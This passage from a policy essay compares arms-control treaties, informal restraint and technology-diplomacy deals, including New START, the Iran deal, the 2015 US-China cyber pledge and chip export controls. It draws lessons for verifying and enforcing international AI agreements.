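Weak checks can be more effective in combination. If three independent checks each have a 20 percent chance of catching the same violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. Together they catch it about 49 percent of the time, which exceeds the 40 percent needed in the earlier example. Two such checks would catch it only 36 percent of the time.

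The checks may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the cheater has found a site nobody suspects, in which case all three checks fail. Otherwise, each has a 40 percent chance of success. Each check still works 20 percent of the time overall, but together they now catch only 39 percent of violations (0.5 × (1 − 0.6³)), so cheating is worthwhile again. The checks could easily fail together in this way if satellite analysts, inspectors and interviewers all started from the same list of sites.

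Baker and colleagues point out that checks can also strengthen one another. A government that builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellites has to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience, and that company's staff become new witnesses. Negotiators should therefore look for checks that fail for different reasons, such as one that tracks chips from the factory and one that relies on staff.

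More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three independent checks wrongly signals a violation 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so in about 14 percent of the periods when the other side is complying. If the other side cheats in one period out of ten, an alarm would mean real cheating only about 28 percent of the time, so a government that retaliated after every alarm would usually punish a partner that had complied.

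### Judging and responding

A written procedure gives the accused government a chance to explain. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly demanding steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips and partial penalties. A joint statement could include the same steps, and a government that refused to answer questions would look more suspicious. Under an unwritten understanding, the accuser has to improvise a procedure, and the accused can deny that it ever owed an explanation.

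Evidence from national technical means is also hard to use. Publishing an intercepted message may reveal how an intelligence agency got it and close off that source, while an accusation without evidence will persuade few other governments. Both sides can discuss inspectors' findings more openly because they agreed to the inspections in advance.

Even a proven violation may go unpunished. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the agreement and the diplomacy around it. It could be similarly tempted to overlook violations of an AI agreement, especially while trade negotiators run the dialogue and an accusation could upset a tariff deal. If a cheater expected a penalty of 12 instead of 25 for being caught, the detection rate needed to deter it would rise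 from 40 to 83 percent, which no method now available for AI could guarantee.

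## What arms control shows about treaties and informal restraint

For a century, arms control negotiators have struggled with violations that are hard to detect and that governments are reluctant to punish. They have tried both written treaties and informal understandings, but comparing the results by form alone would be misleading because the agreements also differed in how well each side could verify the other's compliance, how much both sides wanted the limits, and what later happened to the governments that made them.

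### Three treaties

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of five to three. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to stop building them for ten years, with a few exceptions. There were no inspectors. Governments told each other the size of each new ship and got their other information from naval attachés, newspapers and published budgets.

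The battleship limits mostly held, but the competition moved to cruisers because the treaty did not cap their number. A second treaty in 1930 capped it for the three largest navies. Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than the permitted 10,000 tons, since an attaché could count the ships in a harbour but not weigh them. By 1934, officers who resented the five-to-three ratio dominated the Japanese navy. Japan gave two years' notice of withdrawal that December, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936. Ten months later, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

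The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention, which is still in force, has never had inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and ratified it, but also set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to expand its weapons programme in secret. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

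New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had far better checks. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side told the other how many warheads sat on each missile. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which the host could cover to protect the design. Eight more inspections a year covered sites without deployed weapons. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that American satellites could follow it.

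The warhead count was partly a convention, because each bomber counted as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20. Sixty bombers therefore counted as 60 warheads under the limit but could have delivered about a thousand weapons. Both sides accepted the rule because they normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the aircraft.

Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data. The United States then withheld its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a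 small number during parts of 2024. American officials reached that judgement using only national technical means.

### After New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump called it a "good idea", but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a better one, and his officials wanted it to also cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons.

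The Kremlin confirmed that the United States and Russia had discussed an informal six-month extension in Abu Dhabi. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic. But an American official soon denied that there was any "gentlemen's agreement", according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance*. On 11 February, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did.

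This is the weakest form of parallel restraint, because one side has announced a condition and the other has promised nothing. Neither government appears to have announced an increase above the old limits. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington was not yet talking about deploying more warheads but was ready to use its reserve capacity, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. In September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026).

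On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised in a joint statement to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said the statement would not force anyone to comply, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The year that Putin offered ends in February 2027.

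### SALT II without ratification

Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It also capped missiles with several warheads, which the first SALT agreement had not done. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, which it never held.

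Both governments nevertheless kept to most of the limits, and watched each other mainly by satellite. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" during his 1980 campaign, but when a new missile submarine went to sea in 1985, his administration took an older one out of service to stay under one of the treaty's caps. The treaty would have expired at the end of that year even if the Senate had approved it. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of several violations, including testing a forbidden second type of new missile. In November 1986 the United States exceeded a limit by fitting one more bomber with cruise missiles, but the Soviet government said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

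However, informal observance did not produce the cuts. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when Brezhnev signed, so the 1981 ceiling of 2,250 would have required it to scrap about 250. It never got down to that level, and because the treaty was not in force, the United States had no legal basis for demanding that it do so. Both sides avoided exceeding a level they had already reached, but the Soviet Union would not give up that many existing weapons without a treaty in force.

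### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal between Iran, six other countries and the EU was a political commitment that nobody signed, yet it was more detailed than most treaties. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions.

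The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the enrichment plants with cameras and electronic seals and could follow uranium from the mine onwards. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the eight participants could order it to comply with five votes, so Russia, China and Iran together could not block an inspection. The procedure could take no more than 24 days. Some of the inspectors' powers came from treaties, because Iran already had a binding safeguards agreement with the IAEA and agreed to apply a stricter protocol provisionally.

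From January 2016 the IAEA repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, which is used in some reactors, and corrected this both times. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, arguing that the limits expired too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

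Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That August, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the nuclear deal that let any participant restore UN sanctions without a veto, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran declared the deal over in October. By November 2026 the United States and Iran were in a "frozen war of rival blockades" around the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026).

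The negotiators designed the Iran nuclear deal to catch Iranian cheating and punish it quickly. But the United States openly left the deal when inspectors said it was working, and the other participants had no comparable remedy for the withdrawal.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and American officials could not tell who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. President George H. W. Bush worried most about tactical weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, which are small and easy to steal. He told his advisers to prepare proposals, and about three weeks later, on 27 September, he announced on television that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons and take others off its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later. Russian President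 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

These pledges had no legal force and no inspections, yet according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, they led to the deepest nuclear reductions up to that time, with perhaps 17,000 weapons leaving service. The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and dismantling them in 2003. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* recommends the method for periods when formal talks are stuck, since a president can use it without a legislative vote.

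Russia's cuts are much harder to judge. Corin cites one estimate that the American stock of tactical weapons fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, while the Russian stock fell from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. The uncertainty about Russia's starting figure, 6,700 weapons, is larger than the American cut of about 5,500.

The two governments never agreed on the numbers and declared only the proportions they would remove, as UNIDIR's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* points out. Yeltsin, for example, promised to cut Russia's air-launched tactical weapons by half, and in 2007 a Russian general reported that the air force had done so. Nobody outside Russia could check that claim without knowing the original total.

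American doubts about Russia's compliance have varied over time. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not publicly explained what it had done with several kinds of warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The department's 2017 compliance report did not repeat the complaint, and a report from the early 2020s found Russia in compliance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. In 2023 Putin said that Russia had moved tactical weapons into Belarus, which reversed part of the earlier withdrawal to Russian soil. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, and neither government had to give notice that it was changing course.

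Sceptics argue that both sides would have made the cuts anyway. The American military considered nuclear artillery expensive and trouble-prone, and Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the Russian weapons would have become obsolete and been scrapped anyway. The sceptics are probably right about many of the weapons, but their argument is less convincing about the timing. Bush went further than his advisers had recommended before the coup, and the Soviet arsenal, scattered across a collapsing state, was most dangerous in those months.

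### The missiles in Turkey

The secret American assurance that helped end the Cuban missile crisis was even less formal. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, provided Moscow kept this quiet. Dobrynin then brought a letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that spelled out the arrangement. Kennedy handed it back because he did not want a document that might become public.

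The United States had dismantled the missiles by the end of April 1963. Soviet intelligence could watch the launch sites, which were fixed and above ground, and the United States gave up little because submarines in the Mediterranean could replace the missiles. The understanding worked partly because it required one visible act within a few months, so neither government had to trust the other for long. But the bargain was secret, and until former officials confirmed it about 25 years later, most Americans believed that Kennedy had won by standing firm, which was a poor lesson for later crises.

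### What the form explains

| Agreement | Form | Checks | Conduct | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Treaty | Declared ship sizes, attachés | Battleship limits mostly held | Japan left after two years' notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Treaty | None | Secret Soviet programme | Still in force |
| New START, 2010 | Treaty | Inspections to 2020, data to 2023 | Limits held, or nearly | Expired in 2026 |
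| SALT II, 1979 | Signed, never ratified | Mainly satellites | Most caps held, Soviet cuts did not happen | United States left in 1986 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Political commitment | Intrusive inspections | Iran kept the main limits until 2019 | United States left in 2018, collapse by 2025 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Parallel restraint | None | Thousands of weapons withdrawn | No formal end |
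| Missiles in Turkey, 1962 | Unwritten understanding | Soviet observation | United States removed the missiles | Completed in 1963 |

The Biological Weapons Convention was binding and the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were not, but neither provided for inspections. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history despite the convention, while the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew thousands of warheads under the initiatives. Shared interest explains this difference better than legal form does. In 1991 both governments wanted to get rid of most of the nuclear weapons concerned, whereas the Soviet military wanted biological weapons and thought it could hide them. Some Soviet officials also believed that the United States was violating the convention, and without inspectors nobody could show them that it wasn't.

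Verification mattered more than legal form in the Iran deal. Iran had concealed nuclear sites before, while legally bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the deal, a political commitment with intensive monitoring, it kept to the main limits for more than three years. Sanctions relief gave it a reason to comply, and inspections discouraged secret cheating. But monitoring could not stop the United States from withdrawing after it elected a new president.

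New START comes closest to an experiment on what keeps countries within arms limits, because its parts ended at different times. Inspections stopped in 2020 and data exchanges in 2023, and the treaty lost legal force in 2026. If Russia had kept to the limits only because of inspections or the law, it should have added many warheads after each ended. American intelligence saw no sign of that up to the treaty's last year. Both countries had other reasons for restraint, since they had planned their forces around the limits, and adding warheads is expensive and invites a response. There is less evidence for the period since the treaty ended, because neither side now reports its numbers and less than a year has passed.

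Legal form seems to have mattered most when countries had to give up weapons they wanted to keep. SALT II never entered into force, and the Soviet Union did not make the cuts it called for. New START did enter into force, and the United States and Russia completed its cuts. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives brought deep cuts without a treaty, but largely in weapons that the armed forces could spare. This pattern rests on very few cases. Relations between the two sides were also much worse in the early 1980s than in 2010, which alone could explain the different outcomes of SALT II and New START.

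Every deliberate exit in the table followed a political change. Hardliners gained power in the Japanese navy, and Reagan and Trump each inherited an agreement that a rival had made. The table also includes only famous cases. Many other informal understandings probably failed so early that nobody wrote about them, so the table may make informal understandings look more successful than they are.

### Do treaties trap the honest side?

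The R Street Institute bases its warning against an AI treaty on two cases, Japan's exit from the naval treaties and the Soviet biological weapons programme. It says that when Japan left, the other countries had spent years organising their navies around limits Japan no longer recognised.

However, the treaty did not bind the other four countries after Japan left. One country's notice ended the limits for all five two years later, which gave the others time to prepare. The United States, Britain and France then signed a new treaty in 1936 that let them exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did, and in 1938 they used that clause to allow battleships of 45,000 tons. The American navy had been below its treaty limits for much of the previous decade because Congress would not pay for more ships.

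A better example for R Street would be the treaty's ban on new fortifications at many Pacific bases, including Guam and the Philippines, which were poorly defended when Japan attacked in 1941. But Congress refused money to improve Guam's harbour in 1939, more than two years after the ban lapsed. Voters and legislators who feel safer because of a treaty may be slow to support defence spending when it ends. This complacency is a drawback of treaties, but an informal understanding could cause it too.

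The biological convention supports R Street's argument more strongly, because the countries that complied did not know they should respond. Still, the United States lost less by complying than this suggests. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because the country had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. It would probably have had no biological arsenal in the 1980s even without the convention.

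*No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) argues that Trump was right not to extend the treaty because Russia had stopped implementing it, so an extension would have bound only the United States. Russia had stopped allowing inspections and sharing data, but it apparently still kept to the numerical limits, which mattered more to American security. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, told senators that if both sides dropped the limits, Russia could add warheads faster than the United States could.

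The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could put roughly 600 to 700 more warheads on its missiles. The United States could realistically add 800 to 900, though loading them would take many months for its submarines and longer for its land-based missiles. The Federation also estimates that both countries could load hundreds more weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. In a race to add warheads, the United States might therefore start behind Russia but eventually overtake it.

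The claim that treaties trap the honest side is therefore partly right. When one party withdraws openly, the harm is limited if the others are released at the same time and can catch up. Secret cheating does much more harm, depending on how long it goes undetected and how valuable the banned weapon or activity is. A government that kept an unwritten promise while its rival secretly broke it would be just as exposed, so the danger comes more from poor verification than from legal form. A treaty can increase the danger somewhat if officials take a signature as proof of good behaviour.

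### Do informal deals fall with their makers?

The Iran deal is the standard example of an informal agreement that did not survive a change of president. The other cases fit this pattern less well. SALT II's limits lasted almost six years after Carter left office, under Reagan, who had campaigned against them. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives outlasted the presidencies of Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin, as well as the Soviet Union. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both left office by the end of 1964, but the missiles had already been removed from Turkey, so their successors had nothing to undo.

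Political change can end treaties too. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Earlier presidents had made both treaties with the Senate's approval. New START nearly expired in 2021, and survived because Joe Biden, two weeks after taking office, agreed to extend it. If the Iran deal had been a treaty with a similar exit clause, Trump could probably still have left with six months' or a year's notice. But Barack Obama almost certainly could not have found 67 senators to approve such a treaty, so the realistic alternative to an informal deal was no deal.

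How long an informal deal lasts seems to depend more on how much later leaders must do to maintain it. American law required the president to renew the waivers that suspended sanctions on Iran, some of them every 120 days, so opponents had several chances a year to end the deal. The 1991 pledges required later presidents to do almost nothing, because a dismantled shell is gone unless someone pays to build another.

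Most AI commitments would resemble the Iran deal in this respect. A pause on training requires a government to hold back its companies every month, while the pause becomes more burdensome and lobbyists keep asking to end it. An incident channel needs only a few officials and a telephone, so a new president has less reason to close it, although a government can still stop answering in protest.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

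New START limited deployed warheads, whose destructive power changes little from year to year. An inspector who counted three covered objects on a missile knew that it carried at most three warheads. A compute threshold is a less stable measure, because the same amount of compute can train a more capable model a year later.

Arms control negotiators faced a milder version of this problem. The first SALT agreement counted launchers while both sides were fitting more warheads to each missile. Naval negotiators capped battleships most strictly, but aircraft carriers became the more important ships. Both measures took a decade or more to become obsolete, so negotiators had time to write another treaty.

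Destroying a weapon also achieves more than deleting a model. A developer can copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, onto a few drives, and no inspector could be sure that every copy was gone. AI chips are more like warships, since a government can count them and watch them being destroyed. An agreement to scrap chips could therefore borrow more from arms control than an agreement to delete models could. But many AI chips also do civilian work, whereas the battleships that governments scrapped served only their navies.

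Bush could order tactical nuclear weapons home as commander-in-chief because the government owned them, and nobody made a profit from nuclear artillery. An American president who wanted to act as quickly on AI would have to persuade or compel companies whose investors expect large returns from the systems being restricted.

Finally, a small violation could matter more in AI than in nuclear arms control. If Russia had secretly deployed 100 warheads above New START's limit, it would have had about 6 percent more than the treaty allowed, and the United States could still have destroyed it in retaliation. American officials could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about the count. Many researchers fear that a modest lead in AI could grow quickly if AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If they are right, a similarly small violation could decide the competition, and neither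 government could safely accept the margin of error that was tolerable in nuclear arms control. If progress is slower and rivals can catch up within months, the nuclear record is a better guide to AI agreements.

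## What technology diplomacy shows about informal deals

Governments have also made informal deals about technologies that resemble AI more closely than warheads do. Private companies develop these technologies, sell them worldwide and replace them every few years.

### The 2015 pledge on cyber theft

In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies to steal trade secrets. In the summer of 2015, just before Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington, newspapers reported that President Obama was preparing sanctions. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* describes how Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate a way to avoid the sanctions.

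On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* (2015) reports that negotiators agreed on identical wording, which each government published separately instead of in a joint statement. The wording appears in the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) and as item 48 in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

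The pledge therefore falls between a joint statement and an unwritten understanding. The two governments did not record it in a single document, but neither could later claim to have promised something else. Their lists differed where they had not agreed on wording. China stated in its list that both countries would keep building a "new model of major-country relationship", a phrase the United States left out of its documents.

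Even with identical wording, the pledge allowed ordinary spying on governments and, arguably, theft from defence contractors. Hackers who copied a company's navigation software might be working for an air force, a manufacturer or both. A government could also pay contractors without asking where their information came from, since the pledge covered only theft that the government "knowingly" supported.

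In their 2015 cybersecurity agreement, the United States and China set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue. The dialogue was supposed to review how quickly each side answered the other's requests for help with investigations, but it had no procedure for deciding whether a government had broken its pledge. *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement* (Mussington, 2015) addressed this gap within months.

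### Why the hacking fell

The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed worked in China or for Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. Active break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that, based on this fall, China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

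However, FireEye's count began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It fell further just before Xi's visit, but the decline was well established by then. Afterwards, 13 groups continued to break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

One explanation is American pressure. CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement* argues that the 2014 indictments had a powerful effect and that the threat of sanctions played a key part in moving China. The timing of the indictments fits FireEye's data well. FireEye gives this pressure some weight but also points to changes inside China. Xi was bringing the military's scattered hackers under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign was punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes.

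China may instead have moved the work from the army to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have intended all along to keep stealing without getting caught. FireEye's figures cannot rule this out. If real break-ins had halved and researchers had become only a fifth as likely to notice each one, the recorded number would have fallen by 90 percent, to a tenth of its earlier level (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

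The best evidence of a real decline in attacks is a statement by Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, who had access to secret intelligence and little reason to flatter Beijing. In November 2018 he said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking deal* (2018). China's foreign ministry said the accusation that China had broken the agreement had no factual basis.

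The following month, the Justice Department charged two hackers with working alongside the Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Rosenstein said that this violated China's commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Pompeo and Nielsen (2018) said only that they were "concerned" that it did (*Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers*). They dated the hacking to at least 2014, so if they were right, it began before China made the commitment and continued afterward.

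That caution reflects the pledge's wording. Earlier in 2018, the Australian think tank ASPI (2018) had found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that obviously broke the pledge. It thought the word "knowingly" might have encouraged China to make its operations easier to deny.

The pledge probably helped reduce the hacking for two or three years, but mainly because the United States had threatened something specific if China refused. By 2018 the Trump administration was imposing tariffs and blocking Chinese investment anyway, and Segal and Laskai think China may have concluded that it had little left to gain by complying. Like the 2015 arrangement, the AI incident channel of September 2026 has nearly matching published accounts and a hotline, but no comparable threat seems to back it.

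### Export-control groups

Since the 1980s, groups of governments have controlled trade in dangerous technology through shared lists with no legal force. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven countries founded in 1987, covers missiles, drones and their parts. It had 35 members at the end of 2023, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting complete rockets or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Its list includes advanced computers and the lithography machines that print circuits on chips, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

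These groups turn a political commitment into binding rules in stages. Technical experts propose an entry for the list, and every member has to accept it. Each government then writes the entry into its own export law, and companies then need a licence to sell the item abroad. Exporting without one is a crime, although the government had no international duty to pass the law. Australia Group (2026), the chair's statement from a similar group for chemical and biological technology, stresses that members keep "sovereign control" over licensing.

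The Wassenaar Arrangement also asks its members to report twice a year on certain sales to non-members and on licences they have refused, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2023). A member may still approve a sale that another has refused.

The missile group has had some success. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s after the group's members restricted the parts it needed and the United States pressed it to stop. But North Korea, which never joined, sold missile technology to Iran and Pakistan. Members can also reinterpret the rules for themselves. The United States wanted to export large drones more freely but could not persuade the other members to change the guidelines, so in 2020 it announced that it would treat slower drones as less sensitive.

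The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and its 42 members include Russia and Ukraine but not China. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked several additions to the arrangement's export control list. The members still agree on small changes. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and removed some underwater lights, according to the arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). None of the changes listed in the statement concerned advanced AI chips.

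Consensus is harder to reach in a larger group. If each member independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept it is about 86 percent with three members (0.95³) and about 12 percent with 42 (0.95⁴²). Real governments do not decide independently, and Russia alone can bring the chance close to zero.

Other members have bypassed the veto. Britain, France, Spain and Canada adopted nearly identical controls on quantum computers in 2023 and 2024, and the United States followed in September 2024. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the EU and a growing number of states have adopted controls on items that members discussed in the Arrangement but could not agree on. American and European officials have also considered a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar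 export control regime* (2024).

Because the list is not a treaty, governments that wanted stricter controls could act as soon as their own laws allowed. But their rules now take effect at different times and may differ in detail, so buyers can look for the most lenient seller. The Arrangement still gives governments a common set of definitions. Molnár's *General Debate Statement* (2026) calls the lists a "public good", and countries that have never joined, such as Israel and Singapore, base their own controls on them.

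### Chipmaking equipment

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American manufacturers objected that they would lose business to foreign rivals, especially ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government was already blocking their export to China. The United States wanted its allies to restrict the next most advanced machines too.

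Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023. They published no text, and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte would say very little about it. Each government then wrote its own rules. Japan announced controls on 23 kinds of equipment in March and put them into effect in July. The Dutch controls took effect in September and covered fewer kinds. Neither set of rules named China.

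The secrecy let the Dutch and Japanese governments present their rules as ordinary national security measures rather than a joint campaign against an important customer. China was not deceived, and it announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, days after the Dutch published their rules.

The months between the understanding and the rules also gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, though this was partly because ASML was filling old orders. In August 2023, before the Dutch rules took effect, the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many American officials had expected.

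With no shared text, the three governments had no agreed list to update, so the United States kept pressing for more controls. In October 2023 it used an American rule on foreign products with American parts to restrict some older ASML machines that the Dutch had not restricted. In September 2024 the Dutch government began to license those machines itself, which returned decisions about a Dutch company to the Dutch government. When the United States extended its controls over foreign-made equipment that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had controls of their own. The Netherlands added more measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025.

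The pressure continued in 2026, when members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would push allies to adopt the American restrictions by applying American rules to their companies if they did not. In September the European Commission added equipment for inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks (the stencils for the finest circuits) and machines that clean single wafers to the EU's control list (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). Japan had controlled both kinds of equipment since 2023. The EU's update included commitments that its members had accepted within the Wassenaar Arrangement but that the whole group had not agreed to.

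The understanding has lasted almost four years, through a change of American president, and its controls have become stricter. This is largely because the United States had leverage over the Netherlands. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the Dutch government knew that if it refused to act, Washington could probably restrict their export anyway. The United States has no similar leverage over China's AI developers, beyond the chips it has already restricted.

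### Phase One

The Phase One trade agreement, which Trump and Chinese Vice Premier Liu He signed on 15 January 2020, was far more exact than any of these deals. It had the standard features of a binding agreement, including the word "shall" and a clause on entry into force. China promised that its purchases of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 would exceed 2017 levels by at least $200 billion in total, with a separate target for each sector and year.

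The table adds the two years together. The last column shows how much of its full commitment (the 2017 level plus the increase) China met, as estimated by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank.

| Sector | Promised increase, 2020–21 | Share of full commitment met |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% |
| Farm products | $32.0 billion | 83% |
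| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% |
| Total | $200.0 billion | 58% |

Semafor cited the 58 percent total in May 2026 as a reason to doubt the purchases that China had just promised Trump, including 200 Boeing aircraft. Under the earlier deal, China bought none of the extra $200 billion. Two years at the 2017 level would have come to about $302 billion, so the full commitment was about $502 billion, and China bought about $291 billion (0.58 × 502).

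China had some good reasons for falling short. The pandemic stopped most tourism and student travel, which count as services, and regulators had grounded Boeing's best-selling aircraft after two crashes. Many economists had thought the targets unrealistic from the start. But China also missed the farm target, even though people still needed food, and the total shortfall was so large that the pandemic can hardly explain all of it.

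Because the targets were precise, anyone with trade statistics could follow the failure month by month, without arguing over what counted as "substantial" purchases. But the targets did not give Chinese companies a reason to buy American goods or make the US government act. If talks failed, the agreement let the complaining government impose its own penalty, and a government that considered the penalty unfair could respond only by withdrawing. The Biden administration never used that power. The Trump administration opened an investigation into China's compliance in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, urged the administration to respond with tariffs and import controls.

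An exact compute threshold would have the same strength and weakness. If a country had promised to stay below 10^25 operations and inspectors found a run of 3 × 10^25, nobody could dispute that it had broken the limit or by how much. Its rival might still ignore the violation to protect a trade deal. An AI agreement would also lack Phase One's best feature, because both countries publish monthly import and export figures but neither publishes the size of its training runs.

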